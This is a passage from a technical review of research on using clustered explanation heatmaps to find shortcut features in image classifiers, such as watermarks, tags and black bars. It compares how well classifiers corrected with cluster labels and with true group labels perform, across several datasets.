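The table shows how well the clusters recovered the smaller group in each class. The third column is the number of images the clustering assigned to that group, and the last column is how many of those really belonged to it.

| Dataset and class | Images in the group | Images assigned | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark | 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
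| Squares, symmetric, bright | 10 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright | 10 | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Follicles, not growing | 125 | 92 | 70 (76%) |
| Follicles, growing | 114 | 145 | 92 (63%) |

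Delzer and Bender found no usable clusters for either version of the blond-hair data, for the asymmetric smiling data, or for the healthy tissue in the symmetric Camelyon17 data.

The labels for the larger groups were usually more than 99% correct, but this means little because when 490 of 500 images belong to one group, assigning all of them to it is already 98% correct. The evenly divided classes in the asymmetric versions are more informative. For Squares, the labels were 98% to 99% correct. For healthy tissue in Camelyon17, they were 71% correct in one group and 65% in the other, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

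Bold watermarks were on 20% of the unsmiling faces in the cluster, compared with 2% of unsmiling faces overall. The cluster contained six of the ten images that the researchers were looking for. The cluster is far too inaccurate to use for labels, but it might be enough for someone who only wants to discover that the watermark matters. In this dataset they would not need clusters, since the watermark was already obvious in individual heatmaps.

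### Choosing the settings and drawing the clusters

Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters in the table by hand, using t-SNE and UMAP plots in ViRelAy. They had first tried k-means, DBSCAN and two other clustering algorithms on the spectral embeddings. These almost never produced usable labels, although DBSCAN occasionally did. They suspect that the algorithms could not separate such unequal groups, which fits the tendency of k-means to split a large, spread-out group before separating a tiny one.

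The plots were also sometimes hard to read. UMAP tended to separate the groups more sharply, but it broke the largest group into pieces that someone could mistake for extra decision strategies. In the t-SNE plots, the images often formed a smooth sequence, for example from dark to bright backgrounds, with no clear boundary. The researchers got the most reliable results by comparing several plots.

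The choice of layer mattered more than any other setting. For the Squares dataset, relevances from the sixth layer gave two clear groups, while those from the twelfth, just before the output, scattered the larger group. For most of the other datasets, one of the last layers worked best. This roughly matches Anders and colleagues' suggestion that complex features separate better in deeper layers, but Delzer and Bender still needed a lot of trial and error.

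Twelve layers, five possible numbers of eigenvectors and three ways of preparing the relevances give 180 embeddings for each class, before anyone chooses a clustering algorithm or a plot. Delzer and Bender could recognise a good embedding because they knew which images had the shortcut feature. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results, so the figures in the table are probably better than an ordinary user would achieve.

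Heatmaps that were easy to interpret did not reliably produce good clusters. The maps of the celebrity faces were clear but often clustered badly, while poor-looking maps of the squares gave excellent clusters. Good clusters seem to depend on maps within a group resembling one another and differing from those of other groups, whether or not a person can make sense of them. A developer who tunes an attribution method until its heatmaps look convincing may therefore not be improving the clusters.

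Some clusters formed around features the researchers had not planned. A few tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric dataset, all the images with a bar happened to show healthy tissue, and the clustering separated them instead of the images with an unusual colour cast. With the blond-hair data, the plots often grouped people by background colour instead of gender.

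Delzer and Bender treat these cases as failures because the clusters did not provide the labels they needed. For someone looking for unknown problems, though, the black bar would be a useful discovery, because it predicted the class in the training data but had nothing to do with cancer. The researchers did not test whether the network relied on the bar, so it could be one of the conspicuous features that form a cluster without much affecting the network's answers.

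### Correcting a classifier with cluster labels

Delzer and Bender next corrected each network twice, once with the true group labels and once with the labels from the clusters. They used P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which both need a concept activation vector, and two methods that do not use explanations:

- *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equally many images from each group.
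- *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) continues training the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups with the highest error.

A fifth method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), needs no group labels. It uses an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If the generator has only made the watermark bolder, the person is still not smiling, so CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. The network therefore trains on more pictures in which the watermark and the smile do not appear together.

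Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average group accuracy on new images, first with true labels and then with cluster labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
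| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Averaged over these five rows, P-ClArC raised accuracy by 13.9 percentage points with true labels and 10.7 with cluster labels. For RR-ClArC, the gains were 15.4 and 12.1 points. The cluster labels preserved roughly three quarters of the improvement, which is better than expected from their accuracy.

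This comparison leaves out the four dataset versions without a full set of usable cluster labels. A developer who relied on clustering could not have applied these methods to those versions. On the two blond-hair versions, the developer would have missed little, because none of the four methods that need labels gained more than 2.4 points even with the true ones. CFKD gained 6.4 points on one blond-hair version and 11.0 on the other.

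Much of the difference in results between true labels and cluster labels is noise. On Squares the two sets of labels were nearly identical, yet with cluster labels RR-ClArC did 7 points better on the symmetric version and P-ClArC did 9 points worse on the asymmetric one. Most other differences in the table are no larger than these, except those on Follicles and for RR-ClArC on the smiling faces.

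The noise probably comes from the validation images. The researchers tried many settings for each correction and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on those images. A small group with two images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. A single image therefore changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points, so a poor correction can score highest by luck.

Wrong labels make this choice even less reliable. With cluster labels for the smiling faces, one of the 20 highest-ranked RR-ClArC networks would have done about as well on new images as the best network with true labels. But wrongly labelled validation images made another network look better, so the researchers did not select it. In this case, the cluster labels were evidently good enough to train a decent correction but not to select it. The choice of layer suffered similarly. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond-hair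 data, the first layer did best on the validation images, but the sixth would have done best on new images.

A correction can also raise average accuracy while harming one group, and a developer who looks only at the average would miss this. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, the worst group accuracy was 42.1% before correction. All four methods that use labels raised it when given the true labels, to between 54.9% and 75.6%. With cluster labels, DFR raised it to 57.5%, but it fell to 38.6% with Group DRO, 34.7% with RR-ClArC and 32.2% with P-ClArC. Average accuracy improved slightly in all of these cases.

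CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions, even when the other methods had true labels. Delzer and Bender both helped develop CFKD, and the setup gave it an advantage because its teacher was a network that the researchers had trained on data without the shortcut, as a stand-in for a human expert. The other methods had no such network. CFKD avoids group labels, but a real expert would still have to judge four altered pictures for each of the 1,000 images. CFKD also did not improve average group accuracy on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, where the worst group accuracy fell to 36.2%.

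### Were the conditions too hard?

The original discoveries involved easier conditions. Probably 55 to 60 of the horse photographs in the test half had a source tag, nearly always in the same corner. In Delzer and Bender's datasets, the small groups had ten images and made up 2% of a class. Critical Data advises against clustering very few images, which seems relevant here, although the advice concerns the whole collection rather than one group.

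Ten images can be enough for clustering to find a shortcut. In every small group of the Squares data, the clusters recovered nine or ten of the ten images. But these groups are unusually uniform. Each picture contains only a red square, a background and some noise, so ten pictures with bright backgrounds give the network very similar inputs. Ten photographs of faces with a bold watermark would also differ in pose, hair and lighting, and their relevance maps may have little in common.

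The networks' training may have made the relevance maps less alike. Most networks classified every training image correctly, including those that broke the pattern, but failed on similar new images, so they must have memorised these few exceptions. If a network recognises one exception by an earring and another by a collar, the exceptions' relevance maps will not form a tight group.

Group size cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller groups in Follicles had more than a hundred images, yet the clusters were only 63% to 76% correct. Many follicles were close to the boundary between "small" and "large", so some of the errors may reflect an arbitrary cut-off. The same might apply to the watermark, since every face had one and Delzer and Bender counted it as bold above an opacity of 0.5. But they divided the backgrounds of the Squares data in the same way, and those clusters were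 almost perfect. This suggests that a continuous feature does not prevent accurate clustering by itself, though it may when it is also faint or small.

Pahde and colleagues got much better results in 2025 with medical images, where all nine of the artefacts they looked for formed a visible group. Their planted artefacts were in 10% to 20% of a class's images, and most of the artefacts were either present or absent. Their test was also easier to pass, because they judged by eye whether images with a known artefact lay together in a plot, and a visible group can still miss half of the affected images. Delzer and Bender counted how many images a cluster got right.

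Pahde and colleagues use a cluster as a starting point for labeling. They compute a concept activation vector from a few of its images and use that vector to rank the other images, as they did for pacemakers. A person checks the highest-ranked images, corrects their labels, computes a new vector and repeats the process.

This would probably help with the smiling data. Someone could look through the cluster of 30 unsmiling faces in a minute or two and keep the six with a bold watermark. A vector from those six might then rank the four missing faces near the top of the other 470. Delzer and Bender did not try this, so their results measure clustering alone. The method would not help where no cluster formed, because it would have no images to start from.

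### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues, who ran the study with dog-breed classifiers, raise the more basic objection that explanations can confirm a suspicion but are poor at creating one. For example, an engineer who has never thought of hospital tags may not open an X-ray that has one, or may overlook the tag in its heatmap.

The researchers planted three signals: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a signal if adding it to other images changed the answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time. For networks they counted as sound, the figure was below 10%. They then compared each map with an ideal map, with all the relevance on the signal. For images with the tag, the similarity was between 0.47 and 0.88, so the tag was usually visible. For images with a blurred background, it was between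 0.13 and 0.35, so the maps barely showed the problem even to someone who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues assume people inspect heatmaps one at a time, and did not test clusters of maps. Clustering the heatmaps of all the training images removes part of the difficulty, because the engineer no longer has to pick a tagged image by luck. If the tag is on a fifth of a class's images, those images may form their own group. If it is on every image of the class, as in the bone-age X-rays, there will be only one group, but almost any map from it should show the tag.

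The objection still holds when the engineer has no images with the tag. This can easily happen with a classifier from an outside supplier, who may not share the training data. For example, no carton in ImageNet's validation images has the watermark, so someone with only those images could not have found a cluster of watermarked cartons.

Blur is harder to assess. Clustering can group maps that make little sense to people, as the Squares data showed, so images with a blurred background might still form a cluster. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) offer some support for this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained 200 networks on pictures of simple shapes, 100 with a planted shortcut and 100 without. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it, and tested this classifier on maps from networks it had not seen.

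The heatmap classifier did well even on images without the planted feature. For images from the class linked to the shortcut, it was right 84% of the time when the feature was a small square, 90% for a stripe and 86% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps therefore contained evidence of the shortcut that people would often be unable to see. But the classifier had learned from 140 networks with known answers. Someone auditing a single network has nothing comparable, and clustering that network's maps cannot reveal how they differ from a sound network's maps.

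Cardozo and colleagues also criticise how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. Cardozo's team made some artificial heatmaps that revealed a stripe perfectly and others that were pure noise. When they compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on images without the stripe, the similarity was 0.991 for the perfect maps and 0.996 for the noise. By this measure, a perfect explanation looks about as useless as a random one. The criticism may not fully apply to the original study, where two random images had a similarity close to zero. The two teams had presumably scaled their maps differently.

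Even with a good cluster, a person has to notice what the images share. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 people, one group saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. Their median rating was 3 out of 5 for both sound and faulty classifiers, whether or not the researchers had warned them about planted signals. These participants rated classifiers rather than looking for a feature the images shared, but the result is a reason to doubt that people will spot a shortcut just from seeing the right images.

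The best evidence that clustering can lead people to a feature they did not have in mind is the padded borders of the aeroplane photographs, which Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed only after clustering. A second, weaker example is the black bar on the tissue images, which Delzer and Bender found while looking for something else. These cases do not show how often clustering reveals such features. To measure that, researchers would have to take clusters from classifiers that use a shortcut and from classifiers that do not use one, give them to people who do not know the shortcut, and count the shortcuts they find and the false alarms they raise.
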